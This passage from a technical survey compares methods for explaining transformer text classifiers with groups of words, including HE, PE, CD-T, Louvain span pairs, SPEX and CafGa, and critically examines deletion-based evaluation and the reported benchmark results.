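These models predict words, and the form of a missing word often depends on grammar. Sentiment classification depends less on grammar, and fine-tuning BERT on reviews may change which interactions affect the output. So finding grammar in BERT's word predictions is consistent with finding almost none in the trees of its sentiment classifier.

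Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, provide evidence that the training task matters. They choose a tree's phrases by context independence, which Jin and colleagues required of a phrase score, instead of by measuring interactions. For every phrase, they compare its vector in the full sentence with its vector when the transformer can't attend to the surrounding words, then look for the tree whose phrase vectors change least. If a network builds up meaning from smaller phrases to larger ones, those vectors shouldn't depend on the surrounding words.

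Murty and colleagues trained transformers to translate sentences into logical formulas, answer geography questions the same way, and carry out nested operations on lists. Seven of the eight networks became more tree-like during training. Their trees also moved steadily closer to the correct grammar on the sentences and the list operations, but not on the geography questions. The comparison isn't entirely independent of the parser, because the researchers chose the layer at which to cut off the context based on how well the resulting trees matched the grammar.

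Murty and colleagues then trained transformers on the sentences and the geography questions again, this time only to fill in masked words. The trees no longer grew closer to the grammar during training on either dataset. They limit this conclusion to small amounts of training data, and BERT was trained on vastly more text than these networks.

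## Trees whose groups need not be adjacent words

Under the contiguity rule, a tree for "not very good" cannot have a node containing only "not" and "good". Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, argued for dropping the rule and proposed a method that works without it. The results below come from their revised version, published in 2023.

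### The case against contiguity

Their first argument is that self-attention in a transformer relates every word to every other word in parallel, so nothing in the design makes adjacent words combine first.

The second is about tasks such as MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence lists a buffet as "available" and the second says that a place "has a" buffet. BERT predicted entailment. The deciding words are in different sentences, and the contiguous tree joined them only at the root, which contains every word. Without the adjacency rule, the tree first paired the two occurrences of "buffet" and soon joined "has a" to "available".

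The architectural argument is the weaker one. Attention allows distant words to interact, but a trained network may make little use of this. Singhvi and colleagues found that distance weakens interactions in BERT and GPT-2 more than anything else does, so requiring groups to be adjacent words may lose little in a short film review. Ju and colleagues' sentiment example is a review that calls a band's "courage" in the face of official repression "inspiring". A contiguous tree can also show the link between those two words, at a node that includes the six words between them.

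The case for allowing non-adjacent groups is much stronger in tasks that compare separate pieces of text. Kang and colleagues looked for interactions between sentences in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Their method does not require the sentences to be adjacent, and the interactions it found matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

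### How HE chooses a pair

The method, HE (hierarchical explanation), starts from any existing attribution method. Two groups interact to the extent that removing one changes the other's score:

φ(a, b) = | A(a) − A₋b(a) | + | A(b) − A₋a(b) |.

Here A(a) is the score that the chosen method gives group a, and A₋b(a) is the score it gives a when group b is removed. HE then builds the tree from the bottom up.

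1. Treat each word as a group.
2. Compute φ for every pair of groups, however far apart they are.
3. Merge the pair with the largest φ and score the new group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one group contains the whole text.

With leave-one-out as the attribution method, the made-up outputs for "not very good" give these results.

| Pair | First word's score, second word present | First word's score, second word masked | Size of the change |
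|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −4.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| very, good | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not, very | −4.5 | −4 | 0.5 |

The change is the same in the other direction, so the formula doubles every size without affecting the order. "Not … good" forms first, and "very" joins at the root. (HE really uses probabilities, which give sizes of 0.54, 0.06 and 0.01 and the same first merge.)

This tree shows the negation directly, but its scores are easy to misread. The group "not … good" scores −1.5, while its two words score −4.5 and −0.5. Subtracting the words' scores from the group's gives +3.5, although the interaction is −3.5. Jin and colleagues found this sign error in occlusion scores, and HE has it too because it uses leave-one-out. The tree also has no node for "very good".

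With leave-one-out, HE computes φ from the same difference of four outputs that HEDGE averages over contexts. It takes this difference only once, with all the other words present, and ignores the sign. Ju and colleagues argue that HEDGE's signed score misses words that reduce each other's attributions. Ignoring the sign helps with pairs of interchangeable words, such as "dull" and "tedious", which HEDGE tends to separate.

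Using only one context can also hide redundancy between words. Suppose a review contains three words of praise, any one of which is enough for a positive prediction. Removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of zero, which gives HE no basis for joining any of them. The Shapley interaction index would reveal the redundancy because it also includes contexts in which the third word is missing.

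Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, combine the two ideas. They also measure how much one word changes another's attribution, but they average the change over sets of other words, using Shapley weights. In the example, the Shapley value of "good" is about 0.8. Their method splits this into 2 from the word itself, −1.6 from the influence of "not" and 0.4 from the influence of "very".

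They also keep the two directions separate, whereas HE adds them. In one prompt to the language model Gemma 3, the presence of "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", but "pulmonary" lowered the attribution of "embolism". Baniecki and colleagues describe their language experiments as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, and don't build trees.

The second version of HE uses LIME, with 2,000 masked copies of each text. HE removes a group by refitting LIME's linear model on only the copies that already lack that group, about half of them. This avoids new runs of the classifier and prevents new sampling noise from looking like an interaction. The leave-one-out version needs about 3n² classifier runs for a text of n words, or 1,200 for 20 words. Storing earlier outputs roughly halves that number.

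Building up groups step by step can miss a large group if none of its smaller parts matters. Butler and colleagues found nesting at a rate of more than 80%, so such misses should be fairly rare if that holds for classifiers generally.

### HE's results on BERT

Ju and colleagues explained two BERT classifiers, using the SST-2 development set and 1,000 MNLI pairs. The table gives AOPC in percentage points, averaged over removing the top 10% and 20% of words, by deletion and by padding. L-Shapley estimates Shapley values from nearby words only.

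| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HE with LIME | 52.6 | 84.3 | 68.5 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 50.5 | 76.6 | 63.6 |
| LIME | 48.0 | 77.1 | 62.5 |
| HEDGE | 39.8 | 69.6 | 54.7 |
| L-Shapley | 39.3 | 67.6 | 53.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 38.7 | 66.3 | 52.5 |
| ACD | 35.1 | 60.6 | 47.9 |

HE adds 11 points to leave-one-out and 6 to LIME, but the gain over LIME is less certain. HE's LIME scores from different levels of the tree aren't comparable, so the researchers computed AOPC separately for each of up to ten levels and reported the best. To compensate, they gave plain LIME the best of ten runs. Plain LIME averaged 56.2 in the 2022 version and 62.5 here, while the figures for the other four competing methods did not change. If picking the best run accounts for that rise, picking the best of several results can raise a score by as much as HE's whole lead over LIME.

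If groups that span both sentences were the main source of the improvement, the improvement should be larger on MNLI than on SST-2. It is larger for the LIME version (about 7 points against 5) but slightly smaller for the leave-one-out version (10 against 12). MNLI scores are closer to their maximum and have less room to improve, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

The ablations test the contiguity rule more directly. Ju and colleagues built two altered versions of HE with leave-one-out. One merged groups at random, and the other restored the rule by merging the strongest pair of adjacent groups. Random merging did slightly better than plain leave-one-out on SST-2 and hardly any better on MNLI. The contiguous version clearly beat both, and the original, unrestricted version beat the contiguous one on both datasets.

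So most of the gain comes from choosing groups by their interaction, and dropping the adjacency rule adds some more. But dropping the rule also gives the search many more pairs to choose from. In a 20-word text, the first merge has 190 candidates instead of 19. Searching ten times as many pairs will tend to find a larger measured interaction, even if some of the extra pairs only appear to interact because of how BERT responds to text with gaps in it.

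No one tested whether people can follow an HE tree, although readability is the main argument for the contiguity rule. The groups in an HE tree can cross one another, so the tree can't be drawn above the sentence in the usual way. Instead, each row of the display shows only the newest group and its score. Ju and colleagues decided against a human study because a reliable one would have been too large for their resources. They instead posted their explanations of all the evaluated examples online.

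### How often the strongest pair is not adjacent

Zhang and colleagues' coalition method merges only adjacent pairs. To check how much they lost by this restriction, they tested at each merge on SST-2 whether any non-adjacent pair had a higher density of interactions than the adjacent pair their method chose. The table shows how often one did.

| Merge | BERT | CNN | ELMo | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
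| 1 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 13% |
| 3 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 19% |
| 4 | 3% | 7% | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 3% | 7% | 16% | 14% |

The architectural argument against contiguity should be strongest for BERT, yet BERT's rate of exceptions never exceeds 3%. The LSTM, which reads words in order, has the most exceptions. These results appear to contradict HE's ablation, in which the contiguity rule did harm on the same dataset and kind of network.

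The formula partly explains this. Density divides a pair's interaction by a total that includes the pair's interactions with other neighbours. An adjacent pair has two outer neighbours, but a non-adjacent pair can have four, which adds terms to the denominator and lowers the density.

"Not very good" shows how much the division can matter. The interaction between "not" and "good" is more than four times as large as the one between "very" and "good" (3.25 against 0.75), but its density is only slightly higher (0.42 against 0.35), mainly because "not" has a large effect of its own. With slightly different numbers, the test would have counted this phrase as a case where contiguity did no harm. HE compares the sizes of the interactions, so it ranks "not" and "good" well above "very" and "good".

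The two experiments also cover different parts of the tree. Zhang and colleagues looked at the first five merges, when many groups are still single words and the tree is joining short modifiers to the words beside them. HE's ablation uses groups from every level. A contiguous tree could make good merges early and poor ones later, when it has to join two halves of a sentence to connect one word in each.

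Both findings can therefore be true of BERT. In film reviews, the pair that is strongest relative to its surroundings is nearly always adjacent, but a few distant groups still have large effects that a contiguous tree can't isolate. Zhang and colleagues made this check only on SST-2, so their figures don't cover sentence pairs.

### PE: a faster search

Chen and colleagues also allow non-adjacent groups but replace HE's search with a faster one. Their method, PE (Poincaré explanation), is named after the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which distances from the centre grow without limit towards the edge. A point halfway to the edge is 1.1 units from the centre, and a point 99% of the way is 5.3 units away. The extra room near the edge suits trees, which have more branches further from the root.

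PE trains two projections of BERT's word vectors into this space, one for meaning and one for syntax. The first places each text near a point that represents its class. The second learns from parsed sentences to make the squared distance between two words approximate the number of steps between them in the dependency tree, and a word's squared distance from the centre approximate its depth.

PE then gives every pair of words a cost and joins the cheapest pairs first, much as a standard algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of links that connects every point):

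cost(a, b) = −φ(a and b) + α₁ × distance in meaning + ½ α₂ × (depth of a + depth of b).

The first term, φ(a and b), is the drop in the predicted class's probability when both words are withheld from the classifier, and the α's are weights between 0 and 0.5. Oddly, the grammar term rewards words near the top of the dependency tree, whether or not they are connected to each other. Another oddity is that the formula doesn't subtract each word's individual effect, so φ(a and b) is a joint effect instead of an interaction.

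With both α's at zero and the made-up logits in place of probabilities, removing "not" and "very" from "not very good" lowers the negative score by 3.5, while removing "not" and "good" lowers it by 1.5. PE would therefore join "not" to "very", even though the two words barely interact, because "not" has a large effect by itself.

Chen and colleagues call φ an estimate of the Shapley value, but for a single word it is leave-one-out. They argue that they need not go through all the combinations of words because attention does not depend on the order of its inputs and BERT has learned to fill in blanks. But the orders in a Shapley value are the orders in which words are added to an otherwise masked text, not the order of words in the text. How well leave-one-out estimates the Shapley value depends on whether a word has the same effect when other words are missing.

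In an additive model, leave-one-out equals the Shapley value. In other models, the two agree only by coincidence. In the running example, the leave-one-out estimate for "good" has the wrong sign (−0.5 instead of 0.83).

The experiments covered Rotten Tomatoes reviews, Yelp reviews and TREC, a set of questions that the classifier sorts by the type of answer needed. The AOPC figures come from deleting the top 20% of words.

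| Method | AOPC, Rotten Tomatoes | AOPC, TREC | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 0.352 | 0.220 | 2.2 |
| HE with LIME | 0.195 | 0.072 | 20.4 |
| HEDGE | 0.134 | 0.079 | 70.3 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 0.117 | 0.092 | 16.2 |

On Yelp, PE's AOPC was 0.138, compared with 0.075 for HE with LIME. PE's speed advantage is convincing and should grow with the length of the text, because the time to build the tree rises roughly with the square of the number of words for PE and with the cube for HE. However, PE's projections need training first, while the other methods don't require this step.

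PE's advantage on AOPC is less convincing. Its word scores are leave-one-out plus two smaller corrections, but the comparison doesn't include plain leave-one-out. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, on SST-2 sentences that come from Rotten Tomatoes, plain leave-one-out had an AOPC of 0.420 and HE with leave-one-out had 0.563. In PE's comparison, the same version of HE gets only 0.117. Until someone tests PE and plain leave-one-out on the same classifier, we can't rule out that PE leads only because the competing methods did so badly in this set-up.

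PE does find some sensible groups of non-adjacent words. In a negative review that describes a film as lacking the slightest bit of wit, PE joined "slightest" to "wit" and then added "lacking". On the same review, HE with leave-one-out began with "combination" and "animation". Chen and colleagues picked this as one of two examples for a side-by-side comparison.

### What deletion tests measure

The evidence for both HE and PE is almost entirely AOPC scores. A year before their first paper on HE, Ju, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) that researchers shouldn't use such tests to rank methods at all. AOPC scores a set of words by how the output changes when they are removed, so it is itself an attribution method. When only one word is removed, it is the same as leave-one-out. A method that does well on AOPC may therefore just resemble leave-one-out.

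They demonstrated this with BERT on SST-2, using three methods. One was input marginalisation, which scores a word by replacing it with other words to which BERT assigns a high probability in that position. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced with likely words | Unimportant words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
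| Input marginalisation | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own way of removing words. Ju and colleagues later used both deletion and padding to evaluate HE, which reduces this risk, but acknowledged that AOPC still favours methods based on erasing words. In their results, the ranking depends on how words are removed. With 10% of the words in SST-2 removed, HE with leave-one-out scores higher than HE with LIME under padding (43.9 to 42.0) but lower under deletion (42.9 to 44.1).

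Because of this, recent work mostly keeps the test but states the removal method. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines AOPC as agreement between an explanation's ranking and the model's behaviour under a specific kind of perturbation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical perturbations. This is reasonable for word scores, but trees raise a further problem.

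To compute AOPC for a tree, Ju and colleagues sort all of its groups by score and remove whole groups from the top of the list until they reach the quota, skipping any group that is too large. The tree for a 20-word text has 39 groups, compared with 20 single words, so a hierarchical method has more candidates for the top places. With leave-one-out, a group's score is the fall in probability when padding replaces it, which is also what AOPC under padding measures, so HE is in effect searching for groups that do well on the test.

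Random merging controls for the number of groups, and its small gains suggest that the number alone doesn't matter much. But it doesn't control for the search over possible groups. A program could try all 4,845 sets of four words in a 20-word review and keep the one whose removal lowers the probability most. That set would have the best possible AOPC for four words without explaining how those words combine.

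Another difficulty is that classifiers are rarely trained on text with a fifth of its words missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets the formal condition that a removal test is valid only if the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. An ordinary sentiment classifier doesn't meet this condition because it is trained on complete reviews.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations of seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top 20% of words according to attention or gradients, removed the rest, and compared the result with 50 random sets of the same size. They either deleted the removed words or replaced them with words from other texts. With deletion, the explanation beat fewer than half of the random sets in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Without the random comparison, they would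 have missed this, because removing almost any words changes the output.

Results from the two ways of removing words differed most on e-SNLI, which uses sentence pairs like those in MNLI. For one Llama model, attention did better than 86% of the random sets under deletion but only 43% under replacement. None of the explanations in that study were trees, but the result is relevant to HE because the case for HE depends heavily on sentence pairs, and its tests used only deletion and padding.

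One remedy is to train the classifier further on masked texts before testing the explanations. Basu and Chakraborty object that this changes the model, so the test no longer applies to the classifier people use. They prefer to leave the model unchanged and trust a result only when different ways of removing words produce it. For HE, that would mean using replacement words to repeat the comparison between adjacent and unrestricted merging, and comparing each selected group with random groups of the same size.

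## Phrase explanations for transformers and large language models

Contextual decomposition (CD) splits the network's internal vectors into a phrase part, β, and a remainder, γ, so unlike deletion tests, it leaves no gaps in the text. But Murdoch and colleagues wrote its rules for LSTMs, and a transformer contains several operations that are harder to split.

### Attention, normalisation and residual connections

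Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between words. From the vector of each word i, a head computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that word i gives to word j, and the head's output for word i, are

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) and yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where d is the number of elements in a key.

If CD splits every query and key into β and γ, the product of a query and a key has four terms, two of which mix the phrase with the rest of the text. In an LSTM, CD assigns such mixed terms to γ. In attention, the softmax exponentiates the sum of the four terms, which turns the sum into a product, and then divides by a total over all the words, so no part of the resulting weight comes from only one term. The weight then multiplies the value, which is also split into β and γ.

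Dividing by the total means that more attention to one word leaves less for the others. The made-up numbers below describe one head that sends information to the special marker from which BERT computes its logits. For simplicity, the example omits the marker's attention to itself and uses a single number for each value.

| Word | Query · key / √d | Weight | Weight without "not" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
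| not | 1 | 0.24 | – | −3 |
| very | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 2 |

The head outputs 0.60 for the full phrase and 1.76 without "not", so "not" lowers the output by about 1.2. Of this, 0.73 comes from its own value and 0.43 from the attention it takes away from "good".

Layer normalisation causes a similar difficulty. It subtracts the mean of a vector's elements and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on both β and γ. The rest of the text can therefore shrink or magnify the phrase's part without adding to it.

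Residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, are easy to split because β adds to β and γ to γ. But they let a phrase affect the output through any combination of layers. After the first layer, the vector at "good" contains some information from "not", so later layers no longer operate on separate words. An arbitrary choice about how to split one operation affects every later layer.

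### What SCD leaves whole

Jin and colleagues handled these problems in SCD by leaving the softmax whole and, when the phrase is shorter than a set length, also leaving the normaliser in layer normalisation whole. They assumed that a short phrase hardly affects the normaliser, and they adopted the exception for short phrases because it improved their results.

Suppose one element of a vector is 4, of which 3 comes from the phrase, and the mean is zero. The standard deviation is 2 with the phrase and 1 without it. If the normaliser is left whole, the phrase's contribution is 3/2 = 1.5. If SCD also splits the normaliser, the contribution is the normalised value with the phrase minus the normalised value without it, 4/2 − 1/1 = 1.

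With these shortcuts, SCD reached a phrase correlation of 0.60 on BERT. In a tree, however, a long phrase may exceed the length limit while its shorter parts do not. Some of the apparent interaction between the parts would then come from applying different rules to the phrase and its parts.

### The rules of CD-T

*Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), which has an explicit rule for attention. CD-T processes one head as follows.

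1. Start with each word's vector as a sum, xᵢ = βᵢ + γᵢ. At the input, a word in the phrase belongs entirely to β and any other word to γ.
2. Compute the attention weights αᵢⱼ from the full vectors, as the real network does, and don't split them.
3. Split each value into a phrase part and a remainder, vᵢ = βᵛᵢ + γᵛᵢ.
4. Apply the same weights to both parts, so that the phrase's part of the output is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ βᵛⱼ and the remainder is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ γᵛⱼ.

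Hsu and colleagues note that CD-T could also split the weights, but they found the simpler rule easier to implement and reliable. For a ReLU, they average over the two possible orders, as CD does for tanh:

β′ = ½ [ReLU(β) + ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(γ)].

They write that earlier work had dealt with the other parts of a transformer, and they name linear transformations and functions that act on one element at a time. They give no rule for layer normalisation, which is neither of these.

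In the attention example, CD-T gives "good" 1.33 and "not" −0.73. Together they receive 0.60, exactly the sum, so their interaction score is zero. The attention that "not" takes from "good" appears only as a lower score for "good", which would score 1.76 without "not". The phrase score still depends on context, and the attention step can't show an interaction.

That leaves the ReLUs and similar functions, where the averaging rule also hides much of the interaction. Take two phrases, A and B, and let C be the rest of the text. Substituting the rule into the interaction score for a single ReLU gives

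CD-T interaction = ½ [I(A, B without C) − I(A, B with C)],

where I is the ordinary difference of four outputs. If A and B interact in the same way whether or not C is present, the two terms cancel and the score is zero. With no other text they always cancel, as in the ACD example where "not" dampened "good" at a ReLU. In an LSTM, CD gets much of its interaction from mixed products in the memory, but CD-T has no equivalent for the products in attention. A tree built from its scores could therefore miss many negations.

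### Finding the heads that carry out a task

Weak interaction scores matter less for CD-T's main use, finding circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components that accounts for much of its behaviour on a task. To measure one head's influence, CD-T puts the head's average output over many texts in γ and the difference between its actual output and that average in β. It then passes both parts forward and measures the average absolute size of β at a chosen target. The logits are the first target. The heads that influence them most become the next targets, and the search continues back towards the input.

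CD-T measures a head's effect in one run of the network, while path patching, an existing method that replaces the head's output and traces the consequences, needs two. Hsu and colleagues compared the methods on a BERT model that graded prostate cancer from pathology reports with 85.8% accuracy. Building one level of the circuit took 1 hour 52 minutes with CD-T and 3 hours 37 minutes with path patching.

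Each attention head counted as a separate component at each word position. CD-T's circuit of 30 components recovered 46.0% of the full model's logit for the correct class, and path patching's circuit of 18 recovered 41.9%. Random sets of 30 components recovered only 1.3%, so both methods found components that matter. CD-T's lead over path patching is less informative because CD-T's circuit was larger.

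The revised paper, *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, appeared at ICLR in 2025. It tested CD-T on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. CD-T recovered these circuits with an average ROC AUC of 97%, meaning that a head in the known circuit ranked above a head outside it about 97% of the time. It also cut the search time from hours to seconds.

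In one of these tasks, GPT-2 completes a sentence about an event that began in a given year and must choose a later year for the event's end. Hsu and colleagues found that the full model was right 99.2% of the time. It was right 98.1% of the time with only the attention heads in CD-T's circuit and all the feed-forward layers, and 98.9% of the time with the heads chosen by hand. On a harder task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the CD-T circuit was right on 57% of the examples that the full model got right, compared with 54% for the original hand-made circuit.

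The code for finding circuits includes a safeguard that would be risky for phrase scores. To keep the calculation stable over many steps, especially where β and γ have opposite signs, it sets one of them to zero and the other to their sum. If "good" contributes 5 and "not" contributes −4, one word would get 1 and the other 0. A ranking of heads may still be usable after this change, but the scores would no longer show the opposition between the words, which a phrase explanation should show.

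### CD-T's phrase scores

In a small test of phrases in the 2024 paper, Hsu and colleagues ran CD-T on every sentence in SST-2's validation set, using a BERT model with 92.4% accuracy, and listed the highest-scoring phrases of each length. "A beautiful madness" was among the most positive and "but lead nowhere" among the most negative. Every listed phrase had the right sentiment, but this test is as easy as it was for ACD.

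Eleven graduate students with a background in machine learning also used explanations to try to pick the more accurate of two models. On film reviews and news articles, they did better with CD-T than with LIME or SHAP, with which they scored near chance. Integrated gradients worked about as well as CD-T on the reviews and better on the news. The surveys coloured individual words, so the comparison tested CD-T's word scores. Neither version of the paper measured the correlation between phrase scores and SST's human labels, or checked interactions in negated phrases. It is therefore unknown whether CD-T explains phrases in BERT better than SCD does.

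### Finding pairs of spans with Louvain communities

CD-T has no merge rule, so someone still has to choose the phrases. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) uses attention to choose them. It works with pairs of texts, where HE and PE benefit most clearly from joining distant words. For the premise "Two women are running" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking", a useful explanation would link "two women" to "two men" and "running" to "walking".

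Their method has four steps.

1. Choose one attention head in the classifier's last layer.
2. Draw a graph with the words as nodes and the head's attention weights as links. Keep only links between words in different texts.
3. Run the Louvain algorithm, which moves words between groups to put as much link weight as possible inside groups, relative to what random links would put there. It then treats each group as a node and repeats the process.
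4. Within each group, join neighbouring words from the same text into spans, and pair each span from one text with each span from the other. A pair's score is the sum of the links between its words.

To choose the head, they either trained a new classifier with one weight per head, or cut the marker's final vector into one slice per head and chose the head whose slice had output weights that most favoured the prediction. The slicing is doubtful for BERT because later operations in the layer mix the heads' outputs before they reach that vector, so each slice may contain information from every head.

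Unlike the interaction scores in a phrase tree, an attention weight has no sign, so it can't show whether two spans reinforce or oppose each other. A large weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect on the prediction, since the effect also depends on the value vector it multiplies.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested the method on six models from the BERT family. They used SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI, and FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against evidence. For comparison, they used random pairs of spans and pairs of one human-chosen span and one random span. When given only the top three Louvain pairs, the classifiers kept significantly more of their accuracy than with the comparison pairs. But removing the Louvain pairs lowered the predicted class's probability much less than removing the comparison pairs did. The Louvain spans were often enough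 for the prediction, but the classifiers could frequently make it without them.

An explanation can be tested by giving the classifier only the phrases it selects, or by removing those phrases from the text. The results can differ, which is a reason to run both tests. For example, if a text contains two contradictions, either may be enough for the prediction. In that case, an explanation that finds only one of them does well on the first test but badly on the second, because the other contradiction still supports the prediction.

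Ray Choudhury and colleagues also asked whether classifiers rely on the pairs of spans that people consider important. Three annotators marked related spans in 7,071 text pairs, labelling each relation as a synonym, an antonym or a more general term. In contradictory SNLI pairs, removing the longer antonym spans lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.088 per removed word, compared with 0.043 for random pairs of spans. But in entailments, removing synonym pairs lowered it by only 0.029 per word, compared with 0.042 for random pairs. The annotators' choices were therefore a good guide to what the models used for contradiction, but not for entailment.

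A later paper, *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), uses Louvain spans to generate explanations written in sentences. It scores a pair of spans by the average of its word-to-word links instead of their sum, which can change the ranking. The sum favours long spans because they have more links. For example, six links of 0.1 have a larger sum than one link of 0.5 but a smaller average.

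The same work forms a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which separates faithfulness and plausibility from utility, or whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal. The 2024 paper cites an earlier comparison that found span pairs more plausible than word pairs. This favours showing phrases, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness or utility. The removal tests by Ray Choudhury and colleagues assess faithfulness but not utility.

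### SPEX: groups of words in long texts

Attention weights are also unavailable for many commercial language models. SPEX (Spectral Explainer), the method of Kang and colleagues, needs only outputs. It approximates the value function by a sum of terms for groups of words:

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^(m · k) F(k).

Here m records which words are present, k is a group of words, and F(k) is the group's coefficient. The sign of a term depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's words are present. In "not very good", the coefficient for the pair "not" and "good" is −0.81. Multiplying it by 4 gives an interaction of −3.25, the same size as the Shapley interaction index in the HEDGE example.

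A text of n words has 2ⁿ coefficients, but SPEX relies on most of them being close to zero. It chooses masks that sum the coefficients into a limited number of bins. If a bin contains only one large coefficient, SPEX can identify the group of words it belongs to by changing which words are masked and recording how the sign changes. It decodes the pattern of signs with an error-correcting code, a technique from data transmission that tolerates some noise.

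Kang and colleagues tested this on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length ranges, and measured how well each explanation predicted the classifier's output for 10,000 random masks per review. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average output. The "all pairs" column gives the scores for Faith-Banzhaf, a regression that includes every word and every pair of words.

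| Words in the review | SPEX | All pairs | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | – | 0.66 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | – | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | – | 0.59 |

In the shorter reviews, word pairs account for most of what single words don't explain. This is encouraging for methods that build explanations from pairwise interactions, although HEDGE and HE measure those interactions differently. On long reviews, the regression on all pairs required too much computation, but SPEX still clearly beat LIME. For reviews of more than 128 words, SPEX's explanations had fewer terms on average than the reviews had words.

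In this experiment, SPEX ran the model on 21,504 masked copies of each review of 12 to 36 words, about seven times as many runs as HEDGE's search needs for 20 words. But the number grows slowly with length, to 43,008 for a review of nearly 2,000 words. A smaller setting needs only 1,344 copies for a short review, with some loss of accuracy. Butler and colleagues designed their follow-up method to reduce the number of runs further.

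SPEX also finds groups of interacting words in the prompts of language models that give a true-or-false answer. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, leaving no reason to pull the lever. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX found negative effects from single words in the last sentence and a strong interaction among three neighbouring words, "you", "haven't" and "yet", in a remark about not having stretched. Removing the whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is a useful discovery about the model because the remark should have made the correct answer more likely, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the three-word phrase.

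SPEX outputs a list of overlapping groups of words, and the words in a group may be far apart in the text. A list of 100 groups is more complete than a tree but much harder to take in. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading such a list by hand can be slow and that SPEX needs better ways to display its output.

### CafGa: groups chosen by people

CafGa, the interactive tool by Boyle and colleagues, lets users choose how to group the words. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs as units and then separate out any phrase of interest. CafGa masks these groups in random combinations, samples ten answers from the language model for each masked prompt, and records how often the answers meet a condition such as containing "no". It estimates a Shapley value for each group from these frequencies.

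In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant served only steak tartare, and the customer didn't want raw meat. When each sentence was treated as one group of words, the explanation had a fidelity score of 0.77. This score is based on how the answer changed as CafGa removed or added the highest-scoring groups. After the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", the score rose to 0.96.

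The new groups made it easier to see which facts mattered. But CafGa scores each group separately, and the answer depends on the combination of a restaurant with one raw dish and a customer who avoids raw meat. Its explanation is still additive, with phrases in place of words. Boyle and colleagues also point out that the fidelity score is somewhat circular, since the explanation and the test are both computed by removing text.

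The user study of CafGa had two stages. In the first, six people with machine learning experience and four novices used CafGa to explain answers in five kinds of task. In the second, four people who worked with AI each compared ten sets of three explanations, one from the first stage and one from each of two automatic methods. They chose the explanation in each set that best informed them about the model's reasoning and correctness.

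One automatic method was MExGen, which starts with large units such as paragraphs and divides only the highest-scoring ones into smaller pieces. The other was PartitionSHAP, which calculates Shapley-style values using a hierarchy of word groups.

| Task | Human-made | MExGen | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 67% | 33% | 0% |
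| Prompts containing errors | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Questions requiring several facts | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Questions about a long article | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| **Average** | **64%** | **28%** | **8%** |

With three choices, judges picking at random would favour the human-made explanation about a third of the time, so 64% is a substantial preference. But four judges and ten sets give at most 40 judgements, and a few unusually good or bad explanations could change the result. The judges also weren't tested on whether they could predict the model's answers, and in Hase and Bansal's experiments people's ratings didn't track that ability.

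The first-stage ratings also give reason for caution. On a seven-point scale, novices rated CafGa 3.0 for ease of use, while experienced users rated it 5.0. Yet novices rated it higher for helping them understand the model, at 6.3 against 5.8. They may have learned more because they started with less knowledge, or they may have been less able to judge what they had learned.

### Full trees for large language models

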